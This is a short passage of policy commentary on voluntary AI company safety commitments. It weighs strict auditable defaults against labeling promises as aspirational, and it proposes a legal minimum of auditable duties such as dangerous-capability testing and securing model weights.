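When commitments are voluntary, a strict default may lead companies to promise less. Labeling is less strict, since a company can still make a promise such as "we will release new models responsibly" if it labels it aspirational. But a company could also put that label on every promise it might want to break. A sensible compromise would be for the law to list a few duties that must be auditable, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and securing model weights, and let companies label the rest.
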